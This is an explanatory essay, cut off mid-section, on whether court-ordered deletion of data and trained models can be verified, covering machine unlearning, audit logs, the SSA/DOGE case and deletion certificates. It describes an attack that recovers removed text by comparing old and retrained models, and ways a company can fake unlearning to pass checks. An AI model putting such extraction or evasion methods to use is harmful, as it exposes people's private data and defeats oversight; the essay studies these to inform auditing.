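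Meanwhile, Google has had to keep at least some of the same data as evidence. The *Order Granting Google's Request to Delete Certain Pre-Class Period Data*, a proposed order in the case, refers to a July 2022 ruling that required Google to preserve seven logs permanently. Google wanted permission to delete older entries from them.

That preservation work did produce a useful list of where the data was. In 2021 the court appointed Douglas Brush, a technical expert, as a special master to settle disputes about what Google stored. The process took a year and 21 hearings and conferences. The settlement uses the sources in his preservation order as its framework for deletion. Few people trying to get data deleted from a large company will have such a detailed list, and producing this one took a lawsuit with dozens of disputes over evidence.

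Even so, the map depended partly on Google's honesty. The court penalized Google twice for concealing its Incognito detection labels and the logs that contained them. The first penalty included nearly $1 million in legal fees. In March 2023 the judge found from newly disclosed logs that the violations were "far more extensive" than she had known. The settlement relies on Google's statement that no other labels for detecting Incognito exist.

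Mao and colleagues describe no outside inspection of the deletion. They describe Brush's work as gathering evidence for the lawsuit and mention no role for him afterwards. The settlement agreement may provide for some check, but lawyers listing everything they had won would probably have mentioned it. An inspector could test this deletion fairly easily by sampling the listed logs and looking for old entries with full web addresses. Finding a log that Google had left off the list would be much harder.

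## Deleting a trained model or removing data from it

An engineer can delete one customer's record from a log and leave the others alone, but a trained model contains no such record. During training, software measures the model's errors on a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce those errors. It repeats this many thousands of times. The trained model runs on the weights alone, so it keeps working after the company deletes the examples.

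The company also cannot simply subtract one example's adjustment later. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues explain in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) that each adjustment depends on all the earlier ones. Without example 500, the adjustment for example 501 and every one after it would have been different. The company therefore has to destroy the model or produce one that the data did not influence.

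### Finding every copy of the model

| What to look for | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Final weights | Engineers often keep several versions, including compressed ones that are cheaper to run |
| Checkpoints from earlier in training | A late checkpoint works almost as well as the finished model |
| Optimizer state (running averages of recent adjustments) | It can't run as a model, but with a checkpoint it lets the company carry on training |
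| Fine-tuned descendants | They keep most of what the original learned |
| Distilled descendants | They imitate the original but contain none of its weights, so it may take company records to identify them |
| Embeddings | They usually sit in ordinary databases, where engineers can delete them one by one |
| Downloads on customers' or public servers | The company can ask for deletion but often can't force it |

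Hash searches work badly here, because compressing the weights or training for one more step gives the file a new hash. File size is a better clue. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at the common 16 bits per weight, and its optimizer state can take up another 56 gigabytes. But engineers often save a fine-tuned version as an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works on top of the unchanged original. An adapter may be only a few dozen megabytes, so it is easy to overlook. It is useless without the original, but if the original is on a public website, anyone with the adapter can combine the two.

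A copy of the old model can expose removed text even after the company has properly trained a replacement. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, fine-tuned language models on a set of texts, then repeated the fine-tuning without 10% of them. They gave an attacker the first half of each removed passage and counted how often the attacker could reproduce the rest exactly. With a small model, Phi-1.5, and a collection of news and books, the attacker recovered 0.4% of the passages using the new model alone, 10.1% using the old model alone, and 22.4% using both. With the larger Llama 2, using both models instead of the old one alone made less difference, raising the share from 38.4% to 43.8%.

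The attack works because the removed text causes the difference between the two models. Suppose a patient's removed record says "diabetes", and the attacker is trying to tell whether the next word is "asthma" or "diabetes". Both models give "asthma" a probability of 5%. The old model gives "diabetes" 4% and the new one only 1%. An attacker using either model alone would choose "asthma". The attacker instead scores each word by squaring the old probability and dividing by the new one, which favors words that became less likely after retraining. "Asthma" scores 0.05 and "diabetes" scores 0.16, so the attacker correctly chooses "diabetes".

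An attacker without the old model's weights could instead use its word probabilities, saved while the model was online. This is another reason to guard a sealed copy of the old model closely, even after the company has replaced it.

### What a company could truthfully claim

Achille, Kearns and colleagues (2023), in *AI Model Disgorgement*, introduced a distinction between two types of "disgorgement certificate". A deterministic certificate allows a company to say categorically that the data did not affect the model, while a probabilistic one allows it to say only that any effect is essentially zero. These certificates are technical guarantees rather than signed statements, but they limit what a person can honestly sign. The authors worked at Amazon's cloud business, and the paper came out in the same year as Amazon's settlements over Alexa and Ring.

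Under one classification, retraining is deterministic, as is training separate sub-models on separate parts of the data. Approximate unlearning and differential privacy are probabilistic. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no small part of the data has much effect on the model. Bourtoule and colleagues object that this effect is small but never zero, and that a model could not learn anything if each example had exactly zero effect on it.

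Achille and colleagues also count "dataset emulation" as deterministic. The developer trains one model on the original data, uses it to generate synthetic examples unlike the originals, and trains a second model on those. A court would probably be skeptical, since the second model would not exist without the original data. The second model may also be less accurate. In their test on flower images, a model trained on synthetic images got 52% right, compared with 96% for one trained on the real images.

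### Destroying the model and training a new one

Retraining from scratch gives the clearest result. The company removes the data from its training set, trains again from random weights, or from a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on that data, and destroys the old model and every model derived from it. Retraining the largest models often costs too much to be practical. Achille and colleagues add that a retrained model can behave differently enough to disrupt other software that relied on the old one.

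Retraining takes much less computation if the data was used only for fine-tuning, because the original model, which takes far more computation to train, does not have to change. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) fine-tuned small language models on 1,000 records, then repeated the fine-tuning without 200 of them. The second run took 150 training steps instead of 186.

Retraining removes only the data the company has identified. If the order covers a novel and the training set also contains 300 web pages that quote it, the new model may still learn parts of the novel. Searching the training set for near-duplicates helps, but it has the same limits as searching a laptop.

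Even a thorough search does not guarantee that the new model will never produce something similar to what was removed. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that a model that has learned what phone numbers look like can generate a particular number that was in none of its remaining training data. A developer could also remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman and still have a model that draws him, perhaps because the data includes photos of people in Halloween costumes. The paper also cites CommonCanvas, an image generator that can produce Mickey Mouse although its only training pictures of him were personal photographs.

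The developer could go further and remove everything about comic books, spiders and the colors red and blue, but the model would then be worse at many other tasks. A court therefore needs to decide whether to order the developer to remove the data from the model, keep certain content out of its answers, or do both.

### Training in separate shards

Bourtoule and colleagues designed a method called SISA that reduces the computation needed for retraining. The developer divides the training data into, say, 20 equal shards and trains a separate model on each. The system's output is decided by a majority vote of the 20 models. To delete an item later, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it, which is 5% of the system.

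Within each shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves a checkpoint before each new slice. Retraining can then start from the last checkpoint saved before the deleted item was added. The developer must also delete the later checkpoints from that shard, because the item influenced them.

The savings shrink quickly as the number of deletions grows. If the data is spread at random across 20 shards, each deleted item has a 95% chance of being outside any particular shard. The chance that *n* deleted items are all outside it is 0.95^*n*, so the expected number of shards to retrain is 20 × (1 − 0.95^*n*).

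| Items to delete | Shards to retrain, on average | Share of the system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |
| 200 | 20.0 | almost 100% |

Deleting 60 items at once therefore saves only about 5% of the computation needed for full retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues similarly report that sharding stops helping once there are about three deletion requests per shard. A deletion order usually covers far more than 60 items. If it covered 10,000 images, each shard would contain about 500 of them. With 50 slices per shard, at least one of those images would almost certainly be in the first slice, which would make the saved checkpoints useless.

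To make deletion easier, Achille and colleagues suggest putting all the data from one source into one shard, which the developer can then drop with almost no effort. That would suit a company that bought a dataset from a seller it did not entirely trust. But a model trained on a single source tends to be biased toward it, and combining many such models can work badly.

Sharding can also make the system less accurate, because each model learns from less data. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues handled eight requests on a set of shopping records 4.63 times faster than by full retraining, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, they handled 39 requests only 1.36 times faster and lost more than 19 points. Starting from an already trained model cut the accuracy loss to about two points, but the company would then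 have to be sure that the earlier training used no unlawful data.

Sharding has to be set up before training. Bogen and colleagues point out that an existing model such as Llama 3 cannot be converted to this design, so sharding is of little use to a company that has already received an order about a model trained without it.

### Certified removal

Training twice on the same data gives two different models, because the software shuffles the examples and usually starts from random weights. Certified removal therefore compares how likely each possible model is after unlearning with how likely it is after retraining without the deleted data, rather than checking for an exact match with one retrained model.

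Let *D* be the full training data and *F* the part to remove. For every set *H* of possible models, the definition requires that

P(training on *D*, then unlearning *F*, gives a model in *H*) ≤ e^ε × P(training on *D* without *F* gives a model in *H*)

and that the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. The distribution of models after unlearning must therefore lie within a factor of e^ε of the distribution for models never trained on *F*. If ε is 0, the two are identical. If ε is 0.1, no result can be more than about 11% likelier one way than the other. At 1 the factor is 2.7, and at 5 it is 148, which guarantees very little. Many versions add a tiny number, δ, to the right-hand side to allow for rare failures.

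For simple models, such as linear regression, this is possible. One calculation estimates how the weights would change without the removed data, and random noise hides the remaining error. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (Zou et al., 2025) studies whether such methods stay reliable when a model has about as many parameters as training examples. The proofs rely on mathematical conditions that large neural networks generally don't meet. Bogen and colleagues also say that nearly all of these methods were developed for models that classify or predict, rather than for generative AI.

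The guarantee is also a property of the procedure, so an inspector cannot calculate ε from the model's weights alone. The inspector has to check that the company ran the right procedure on the right data.

### A model of audits by a regulator

*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition to work out how a company and a regulator might behave. The company chooses ε. A higher value means less thorough removal, which keeps the model more accurate but makes a fine more likely. The regulator chooses the number of tests, *m*, and fines the company if it fails any of them.

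The definition of certified removal puts a floor on how often even the best possible test will miss incomplete removal. The authors assume that the regulator has this ideal test and that the results of repeated tests are independent. If false alarms are rare, the chance of catching the company is then about

1 − e^(−*m*ε)

If ε is 3, a company fails a single test 95% of the time. If ε is 0.1, it fails a single test about 10% of the time and at least one of ten tests 63% of the time. In the paper's simulations, a company that fails must redo the removal to a standard of 0.1. But by the paper's own formula, a company that had met that standard from the start would still fail a ten-test audit 63% of the time, a problem the paper doesn't discuss.

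The regulator can sometimes run fewer tests when a company has more data to remove. Removing more data does more damage to the model, so the company is tempted to remove it less thoroughly, which is easier to detect. In the simulation with a fine of 20 times the cost of a test, the regulator could test less once the company had to remove more than 4.5% of its training data. With low fines, the regulator should keep increasing its testing as the amount of data to remove grows. Raising the fine makes companies more thorough, but each increase has less effect than the last.

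In the same model, the regulator always gets a higher payoff if it announces the number of tests in advance. But that payoff includes income from fines as well as thorough deletion, and a regulator that cares enough about the money would accept weaker deletion.

The assumption that tests are independent is probably the weakest. The paper acknowledges that tests of the same model may make the same mistakes, in which case a tenth test would add little to the first nine. It also assumes that the regulator knows key properties of the model and what share of the data the company has to remove. The experiment used a model with 7,850 weights, trained on 1,000 handwritten digits. The results are useful for thinking about incentives, but the numbers are not a sound basis for setting a fine or a testing schedule.

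### Approximate unlearning

A company that has an ordinary large model and can't afford to retrain it has to use approximate unlearning. A common method, gradient ascent, reverses training on the unwanted examples, adjusting the weights to make the model's predictions of them worse. Ordinary training on other examples is meant to limit the damage. Another method, SCRUB, trains the model to match the original model's outputs on the data the company may keep and to diverge from them on the data it must remove.

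Gulati and Wunder compared three such methods with actual retraining. To pass, a model had to meet all of these conditions:

- A standard test could barely distinguish the removed records from records that had never been in the fine-tuning data.
- The model's error on the removed records moved at least half as far as retraining would have moved it, while its error on the other records hardly changed.
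- Its ability to predict other text got at most 10% worse.

The retrained model passed in all three repetitions, while none of the tested settings of the approximate methods did. Gentle gradient ascent changed the model too little, and strong gradient ascent badly damaged it. Four of seven settings seemed to succeed when judged by the first condition alone, but the resulting models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose at least twelvefold on records they were supposed to keep. The experiment covered only fine-tuning, and the comparison used a model with about 1 billion weights, so larger models might do better.

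Unlearning also has a theoretical limit, because a method that uses only the data to be removed, and ignores the training history, cannot match retraining in every case. Developers usually train language models in stages, and *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) finds that the order of the stages affects what happens during unlearning. When models had gone through the same stages in different orders, the amount of ability they lost on a set of math problems varied by more than 20%.

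### Output filters

A filter checks the model's answers and blocks some of them before the user sees them. It removes nothing from the weights, so the blocked content is available again if someone copies the weights and runs them without the filter.

A filter can require the company to keep more of the material. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognize him, and Bogen and colleagues note that its developer would probably train it on pictures of him. A company could therefore retrain its main model without those pictures and still have a system that depends on them.

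Filters can be a sensible addition to an order, especially when a retrained model might still generate private information. But a company that has only added a filter should not swear that it has removed anything from its model.

### Getting "unlearned" content back

Researchers test approximate unlearning by trying to recover what it was supposed to remove. One of the easiest ways is to compress the model. Companies often save money by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which limits each weight to 16 possible values. Suppose the compressed model can store only multiples of 0.05, and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.310 to 0.318. Both round to 0.30, so compression undoes the change.

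Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, tested how compression affects seven unlearning methods on a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Compression to 4 bits brought back removed content in models that had passed audits at 16 bits, but compression to 8 bits did not. No method achieved all three of strong removal, a useful model and resistance to compression. An inspector should therefore test the version that customers use.

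Some newer methods are better at keeping removed material from returning when a model is compressed, though not always. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that after 4-bit compression, its model's score for reciting removed news articles rose from 1.1 to 5.8, and its score for knowing their contents rose from 19.4 to 28.8. With removed books, both scores fell. *RepSelect* (2026) reports that compression raised the probability of correct answers about removed biology material by at most 0.1 points.

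Rewording a question can also expose material that a model was supposed to have forgotten. *TULIP* (2026) found that two established methods, NPO and SimNPO, did much worse on reworded questions about the removed material because they had mainly suppressed answers to the original wording. *TULIP*'s own method handled rewording well but was weaker after 4-bit compression, so passing one of these tests is little evidence that a method will pass the others.

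A tougher test is to train the model a little more on related material and see whether the old knowledge returns. This was the strongest attack in *RepSelect*'s experiments for every unlearning method tested. The knowledge returning doesn't prove that the model kept it, because any model will learn a subject if trained for long enough. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) recommends giving the same extra training to a model that never had the removed data. If the unlearned model recovers consistently faster, it probably kept some traces. But this comparison requires a model retrained without the data, and a company that already had one could use it instead of the unlearned model.

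### Whether an outsider can check

Many outside checks use membership inference, which tests whether a model predicts a record unusually well compared with records it was not trained on. Zhang, Das and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that the usual version of this test is not sound evidence. To trust a positive result, a court would need to know how often the test gives one for a model that never used the data. For large models, nobody can afford to train enough versions without the data to measure that rate.

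In Gulati and Wunder's experiments, a score of 0.5 means that the test cannot distinguish removed records from unused ones. With a collection of books, two models retrained without the removed records scored 0.12 and 0.26, so the test would have rejected a perfect deletion. The unused books were of a different sort from the removed ones, and the test was partly detecting that difference. When the researchers took the unused books from the same pool as the removed ones, the second model's score moved to 0.52. They did not repeat this with the first model.

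The tests' flags are also less reliable when few records have been deleted. Two of their tests ranked deleted records above others more than 99% of the time. But if only one record in 101 had been deleted, just 37% to 79% of the records those tests flagged would be deleted ones.

Zhang and colleagues suggest planting canaries, which are random strings that a data owner adds to a document before publishing it. Suppose an author picks one code at random from a million possible codes. If a model assigns that code a higher probability than nearly all the others, chance is an unlikely explanation. This works well, but only for documents that already contained a canary when they entered the training set.

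These problems arise even when the company is honest, and a dishonest one could also try to fake the deletion. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) faked deletions from models that classify images. To fake removing a whole category, they changed only the model's last layer. To fake removing individual pictures, they left the model unchanged and intercepted questions about those pictures, returning its answers for similar pictures it had never trained on. About 97% of the fakes passed checks based only on the model's answers.

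Their alternative compares what happens inside the original and new models, both for the removed pictures and for others the company could keep. It was correct 98.9% of the time for whole categories and 94.9% for individual pictures, and it rejected more than 99% of the fakes. It was worse at detecting incomplete removal. A company that had removed three quarters of a category still passed 84% of the time, and one that had removed three quarters of the individual pictures passed 65%.

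This check needs both the original model and the new one, so a court that wants it should keep the old weights under seal until the inspector has finished. The inspector also has to trust that the company has handed over the models it uses. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on chatbots.

A company can also forge its training logs. Models are trained on small batches of data, and *zkUnlearner* (2025) describes how a dishonest developer could look for a batch of permitted data that would adjust the weights in almost the same way as a batch containing the forbidden data. The log would then list only permitted data, even though the model had been trained on the forbidden data. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) shows that producing such a log is computationally feasible, and concludes that a membership test alone would not stand up in court. *Towards Reliable Forgetting*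 (2025), a survey of verification methods, assumes that a dishonest company controls the whole training process and may also adjust the final model to pass whatever test it expects.

*zkUnlearner* instead proposes zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets a company show, without revealing its data, that it ran a specified computation on that data. These proofs usually take far more computing power than the computation itself, which makes them hard to use for large models. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) lists both unlearning and the verification of training data as unsolved. Even a proof that the new model is free of the deleted data would not show whether the company had kept the old model.

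## What audit trails can show about deletion

A company's audit trail usually gives better evidence of whether it has secretly kept an old model or a copy of the data. Software writes most of the entries automatically, often before anyone expects a dispute, so they are harder to tailor to a court case than a statement written afterwards. But engineers mostly set up logs to fix faults and catch intruders, and many logs are deleted within months.

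### Which records matter and how long they last

The periods below are mostly the big cloud providers' standard settings as of 2025. Customers can usually pay to keep logs for longer.

| Record | Question it answers | Common default |
|---|---|---|
| Access log | Which account opened or searched the data, and when? | Often off for stored files; 30 days on Google Cloud once switched on |
| Download and sharing log | Who downloaded a file or created a link to it? | About six months in Microsoft 365 and Google Drive |
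| Cloud administration log | Who changed permissions, copied a disk or turned off a backup? | 90 days on Amazon and Microsoft, 400 on Google |
| Deletion-job record | What did the software try to delete, and what failed? | No standard; engineers often choose a few weeks |
| Backup catalogue | Which backups contain the data, and when do they expire? | Usually as long as the backup itself |
| Key-destruction record | When did the provider destroy the encryption key? | Same as the administration log |
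| Training record | Which datasets and checkpoints went into which model? | Until someone deletes it, if anyone made one |

The biggest gap in an audit trail is often in the access logs. Amazon and Google record by default when someone creates or removes a storage area, but usually not when someone reads a file inside it, because there are so many reads that logging them costs extra. A company that never turned on read logging can't reconstruct those records later.

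Deletion-job records are most useful when they include failures. If a job was supposed to remove 10,000 photos and removed 9,940, someone has to explain the other 60. For encryption keys, an inspector should look for a record that the key was destroyed rather than a record of the request, because Amazon waits 7 to 30 days before destroying a key, and an administrator can cancel during that time.

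Short log retention can leave even a careful company without evidence of a deletion. The online shop that deleted a customer's record on day 10 had to wait until day 220 for its last backup to expire. If its administration log kept entries for 90 days, those from day 10 disappeared on day 100, four months before the shop could swear that the last copy was gone. A legal hold therefore needs to cover the logs as well as the data.

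### Logs that reveal tampering

An engineer with permission to delete customer records may also be able to edit the log. Write-once storage prevents this because files in it can't be changed or deleted before a set date. In the strictest mode of Amazon's version, even the account's owner can't remove a locked file early without closing the account.

Chained hashes don't prevent tampering, but they can expose it. The software hashes the first log entry, then hashes the second entry together with the first hash, and continues in the same way:

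hash *n* = H(hash *n* − 1, entry *n*)

If someone changes entry 500, hash 500 and every later hash change. But a laptop can compute a million hashes in about a second, so a company with the only copy of the log could rewrite an entry and rebuild the chain. To detect this, someone outside the company needs an earlier hash to compare against. If the company sends its latest hash to a neutral examiner every hour, it can secretly rewrite only the entries made since it last sent one.

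Checking an early entry this way means working through all the later ones, which may contain other people's information. A hash tree avoids that. The software hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, is left. To prove that entry 5 belongs to a tree of eight entries, the company supplies that entry and three hashes: those for entry 6, entries 7 and 8 together, and entries 1 to 4 together. The inspector combines them and checks that the result matches the root.

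Each round halves the number of hashes. Since 2^20 is 1,048,576, a tree of a million entries has 20 rounds, and proving that one entry belongs to it takes about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Doubling the length of the log adds only one hash to the proof. Browser makers rely on public logs built this way to catch fraudulent website certificates.

These methods protect only what somebody put in the log. If an engineer photographs a screen or copies files to an unmonitored server, the log has no entry for it, and the tree still passes every check. An inspector can confirm that a company recorded the deletion of 40 copies, and when, but not that there were only 40. An entry that was false when the company wrote it will also pass.

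A permanent log can itself preserve personal data. Replacing Social Security numbers with their hashes doesn't solve this, because there are only a billion possible nine-digit numbers and an ordinary computer can hash them all in minutes. Random record numbers are safer, as long as the company eventually destroys the list that links them to people.

### Tracing what the company made from the data

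Data lineage is the record of where data came from and where it went. In a well-organized company, every program that processes data logs the files it reads and writes. An engineer can then trace an unlawful dataset forward to a cleaned copy, a training set, a model, and the fine-tuned and distilled versions of that model. If an order covers derived work product, a company without this record has to guess which products to delete, or delete everything that might have used the data.

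Tracing data into models depends on training records. A good record lists the hashes of the training files, the code version, the starting checkpoint and the hash of the finished weights. If engineers leave out the starting checkpoint, a fine-tuned model can look unrelated to the model it came from. If the company sent a hash of the record to an outsider at the time of training, it could not invent a new history after a deletion order, though the original record could still be false.

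If an audit trail is missing a processing step, an engineer can't use it to trace unlawful data past that step. Suppose a company records 95% of its processing steps, and a model is five steps away from the unlawful data. If the gaps are random, the chance that an engineer can trace the data to the model is 0.95^5, or about 77%.

Large companies can struggle even to locate the data they would have to delete. In March 2022, in a privacy lawsuit that grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a court-appointed special master asked two Facebook engineers where the company kept users' data. One of them, Eugene Zarashaw, doubted that any single person could say, and thought it would take a significant team effort to find out. Facebook later replied that this was no surprise in such a complex system. That is a fair explanation, but someone who signs a statement about deletion still needs to know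 where the data is.

### The Social Security data

In February 2025 two unions and a retirees' group sued the US Social Security Administration (SSA) for giving personal data to staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting operation then associated with Elon Musk. On March 20 Judge Ellen Hollander, in Maryland, issued a temporary order cutting off the DOGE staff's access.

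Her preliminary injunction of April 17, the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Order* (2025), also required DOGE and its staff to "disgorge and delete" all non-anonymized personal data they had obtained from SSA's systems since January 20, but set no deadline for the deletion. The government had six days to report what it had done to comply, but the points it specifically had to certify covered training, background checks, paperwork and the need for access, not deletion.

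The Supreme Court suspended the injunction on June 6, 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration*. The duty to delete had therefore been in force for 50 days. In April 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit threw out the injunction in *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (2026).

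In a part of the opinion that two colleagues joined, Judge Toby Heytens wrote that the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm, partly because a court could later order the staff to destroy the data "or work derived from such data". That remedy works well if someone knows where the copies are. He was relying on evidence from April 2025, which described SSA's DOGE team as eleven people, all inside the government.

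By then the government had cast doubt on that by filing a notice in January 2026 that corrected its earlier evidence. Swift (2026), a lawyer for the plaintiffs, forwarded the notice to the appeals court. Heytens called the admissions "alarming", but the court could consider only what was before Judge Hollander when she ruled.

| Event in 2025 | What SSA could establish | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
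| March 3: a DOGE team member emails an encrypted file | The date and the recipients | The exact contents, and whether two people copied on the email had the password |
| March 7 to 17: team members share data through Cloudflare, an outside internet company | That they used links to share it | What they shared, and whether it is still on the server |
| March 24: searches of the Numident, SSA's master file of Social Security number holders | One person searched for personal data until about 9:30 a.m.; SSA cut off access around noon | Whether that person copied any results |
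| March 26 to April 2: access to ten groups of tables containing personal data | The employee never used it to search or view personal data | Little, if the log was complete |
| April 9 to June 11: access to a call center profile | When SSA granted and revoked it | Whether the employee saw personal data |

The last two rows show why some logs are more useful than others. For the tables, SSA could say that nobody had used the access. Staff also use the call center profile for ordinary statistics, so its use alone would not show whether someone saw personal data. In January the government said it did not know whether anyone had. By April, in the Social Security Administration's *Defendants' Motion to Rescind or Stay Court's April 14 Order* (2026), it said there was "no evidence" of access to personal data. Both statements can be true, but "no evidence" is reassuring only if the system would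 have recorded the access.

SSA believes the encrypted file held the names and addresses of about 1,000 people. A file is effectively deleted if nobody can open it, but SSA's failure to open this one doesn't show that nobody else can. The email was addressed to the Department of Homeland Security, which presumably had the password, and the notice contains no mention of SSA asking the department for it.

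The Cloudflare episode is more worrying. On March 12, while the sharing was going on, SSA's chief information officer, Michael Russo, swore that SSA had safeguards to ensure that no private or commercial servers had been "integrated with SSA systems". He also said that SSA monitored its network continuously. SSA maintains that this is still accurate, and it may literally be, since sending someone a link doesn't integrate a server with SSA's systems. But SSA learned about the sharing only from a review of records it obtained in or after October 2025, more than six months later.

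A log kept for 180 days would have lost its last entries about the sharing by mid-September. Under federal guidance, agencies should generally keep important logs for thirty months. GAO, the US Congress's auditing office, had recommended that SSA fully implement the government's logging requirements, and in 2025 it still listed that recommendation as open. An audit for the SSA Office of the Inspector General rated the agency's security program "Not Effective" for fiscal year 2025, with detection among the weak areas. Either finding would help explain this gap without proving that a missing log caused it.

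Better network logs would have filled only part of the gap. They might have shown which computer sent data to Cloudflare, when, and how much. The contents would normally have been encrypted, and traffic to Cloudflare looks ordinary because roughly a fifth of websites use it. Cloudflare might have records of who uploaded files or opened the links. SSA said it could not determine what was on the server because Cloudflare is a third party, but its notice does not mention any request to the company.

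Within days, Democracy Forward (2026), the legal group representing the plaintiffs, asked the government to confirm that it was preserving records of the Numident searches and to say what had happened to the data on the outside server. In March, in *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Their Motion to Lift Stay* (2026), the group complained that the government had not tried to recover the data and warned that evidence could disappear. This is one side's argument, but the notice doesn't describe a recovery attempt either.

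Other copies may exist. *SSA sued by watchdog over nonresponses to DOGE-related FOIA requests* (Bracken, 2026) describes two whistleblower allegations. One is that DOGE staff put a copy of the Numident on a cloud server without following the usual security procedures. The other is that a former DOGE engineer told coworkers he had put Numident data and death records on a thumb drive and planned to share them with his new employer. If the second is true, SSA's computers might have a record of the drive, but they could not record where it went after it left the building. The watchdog group American Oversight sued in November 2026 for documents, including messages that mention thumb drives. According to its complaint, SSA had produced none.

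Logs worked better for a narrower question at the National Labor Relations Board, another federal agency. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* examined sign-in records, which are good evidence of whether someone used a system, and found that a DOGE team had requested access to several systems but had not used them. The finding covers only access from April 16, 2025, onward, because the board's inspector general was already investigating earlier access.

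GAO's *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (2026) reports that one DOGE employee at the Treasury had access to three payment systems. MeriTalk's *DOGE Access to Treasury Payment Systems Created IT Security Risks* reports that the bureau running those systems had not set its security tools to detect and block unencrypted payment information, and that the employee improperly sent some outside. Blocking such a message is more useful than logging it, because once the data has left, deletion depends on whoever received it.

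The government now argues that the SSA case is moot because everyone on the DOGE team has left the agency. Leaving ended their access to SSA's systems, but it didn't delete any data they took, and SSA's logs can't record what they do next. The government cites *Church of Scientology v. United States* (1992) for the rule that a case is moot when a court can't provide any effective relief. But the Supreme Court held that the dispute in that case was not moot, because a court could still order the government to return or destroy its copies. Heytens cited the same decision to support ordering destruction.

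The government also argues that the lawsuit challenges the original grant of access rather than any later misuse of data, which is a stronger argument for limiting what the plaintiffs can investigate. Judge Hollander still refused to withdraw her order letting them gather evidence, according to Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*. There appears to be no public account yet of what was on the Cloudflare server. In a parallel case over federal personnel records, a judge ruled in October 2026 that the government had unlawfully given DOGE access. The plaintiffs there are still asking for any copies that DOGE staff hold to be deleted, according to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026).

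### The records that orders require

Unlike Judge Hollander's injunction, the FTC's order against Everalbum, the photo app company, has a record-keeping clause. The company must create certain records for ten years and keep each one for five. These records include financial accounts, staff records, customer complaints, copies of its public claims about privacy, and "all records necessary to demonstrate full compliance".

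The staff records must cover everyone who worked on any aspect of the order, with their job titles, contact details and dates of service. Years later, an investigator could use these records to find the engineer who deleted the models and ask how it was done.

The catch-all phrase could include system logs, but the clause doesn't name any, and Everalbum is the first to decide which records are "necessary". A spreadsheet with "deleted" typed beside each model might satisfy a cautious lawyer while giving an engineer almost no evidence that the models were deleted. The clause also doesn't require Everalbum to protect the records from later editing.

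Everalbum had ninety days to destroy its models, so it could discard the records of that destruction a little over five years after the order, even though the order lasts at least twenty years. If an old model turned up in year seven, the records that could be used to explain it might be gone. The recordkeeping clause covers records created after the order, but the history of which photos went into which models predates it. Without that history, the FTC can't check whether the company's list of affected models was complete.

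A better clause would require the company to stop deleting old logs on the day the order arrives, and to save the lineage of the covered data before deleting any of that data. For each copy, the company would record the location, the hash, the time and method of deletion, and the account that deleted it. It could send the regulator the root hash of these records every day without revealing their contents. A million entries of 500 bytes take up only half a gigabyte, so the company could keep them for as long as the order lasts. The company should also have to list the systems that had no logs, because an unrecorded copy is most likely to be on one of them.

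## What a certificate of deletion proves

A completed deletion is usually reported in a certificate, which the court, regulator or opposing party may accept without looking at any logs. How much the certificate proves depends on who signed it, what that person knew and what happens to them if it is false.

### Four kinds of certificate

| Certificate | Who signs | What the signer saw | Penalty for a falsehood | What remains unverified |
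|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party's sworn statement | The person under the order, or a company officer | Often only what staff reported | Perjury, if the signer knew it was false | Whether staff found every copy |
| Vendor's destruction certificate | A disk-shredding firm or a storage provider | The equipment or account it handled | Usually a claim for breach of contract, or for fraud if the vendor lied | Copies the customer made earlier or keeps elsewhere |
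| Independent examiner's report | A forensic examiner | The devices and accounts that someone handed over | Perjury if sworn, and damage to the examiner's career | Devices and accounts that nobody disclosed |
| Cryptographic or hardware attestation | No person; a chip adds a digital signature | Nothing beyond the state of one device or key | None for the chip, though anyone who uses it to deceive a court can be punished | Copies on other devices, and flaws in the chip |

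Perjury carries up to five years in prison under US federal law. An honest mistake is not perjury, so a company can reduce the risk of a charge by having someone who knows very little about the deletion sign the certificate. An order can prevent this by also requiring a statement from the engineers who did the work.

A vendor's certificate is narrower but easier to check. It usually lists the serial number of each destroyed disk, which an inspector can compare with the company's purchase records. If the company bought 31 disks and has certificates for 30, the remaining disk still has to be accounted for.

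If a company has altered a model instead of destroying it, a certificate of deletion is only as reliable as the unlearning tests behind it, and a dishonest company can fake the results of many of those tests.

### The Cambridge Analytica certificates

Facebook relied on written assurances of deletion for more than two years after it learned that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had its users' data. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, had collected the data with a personality quiz app and sold it to the firm through his company, Global Science Research.

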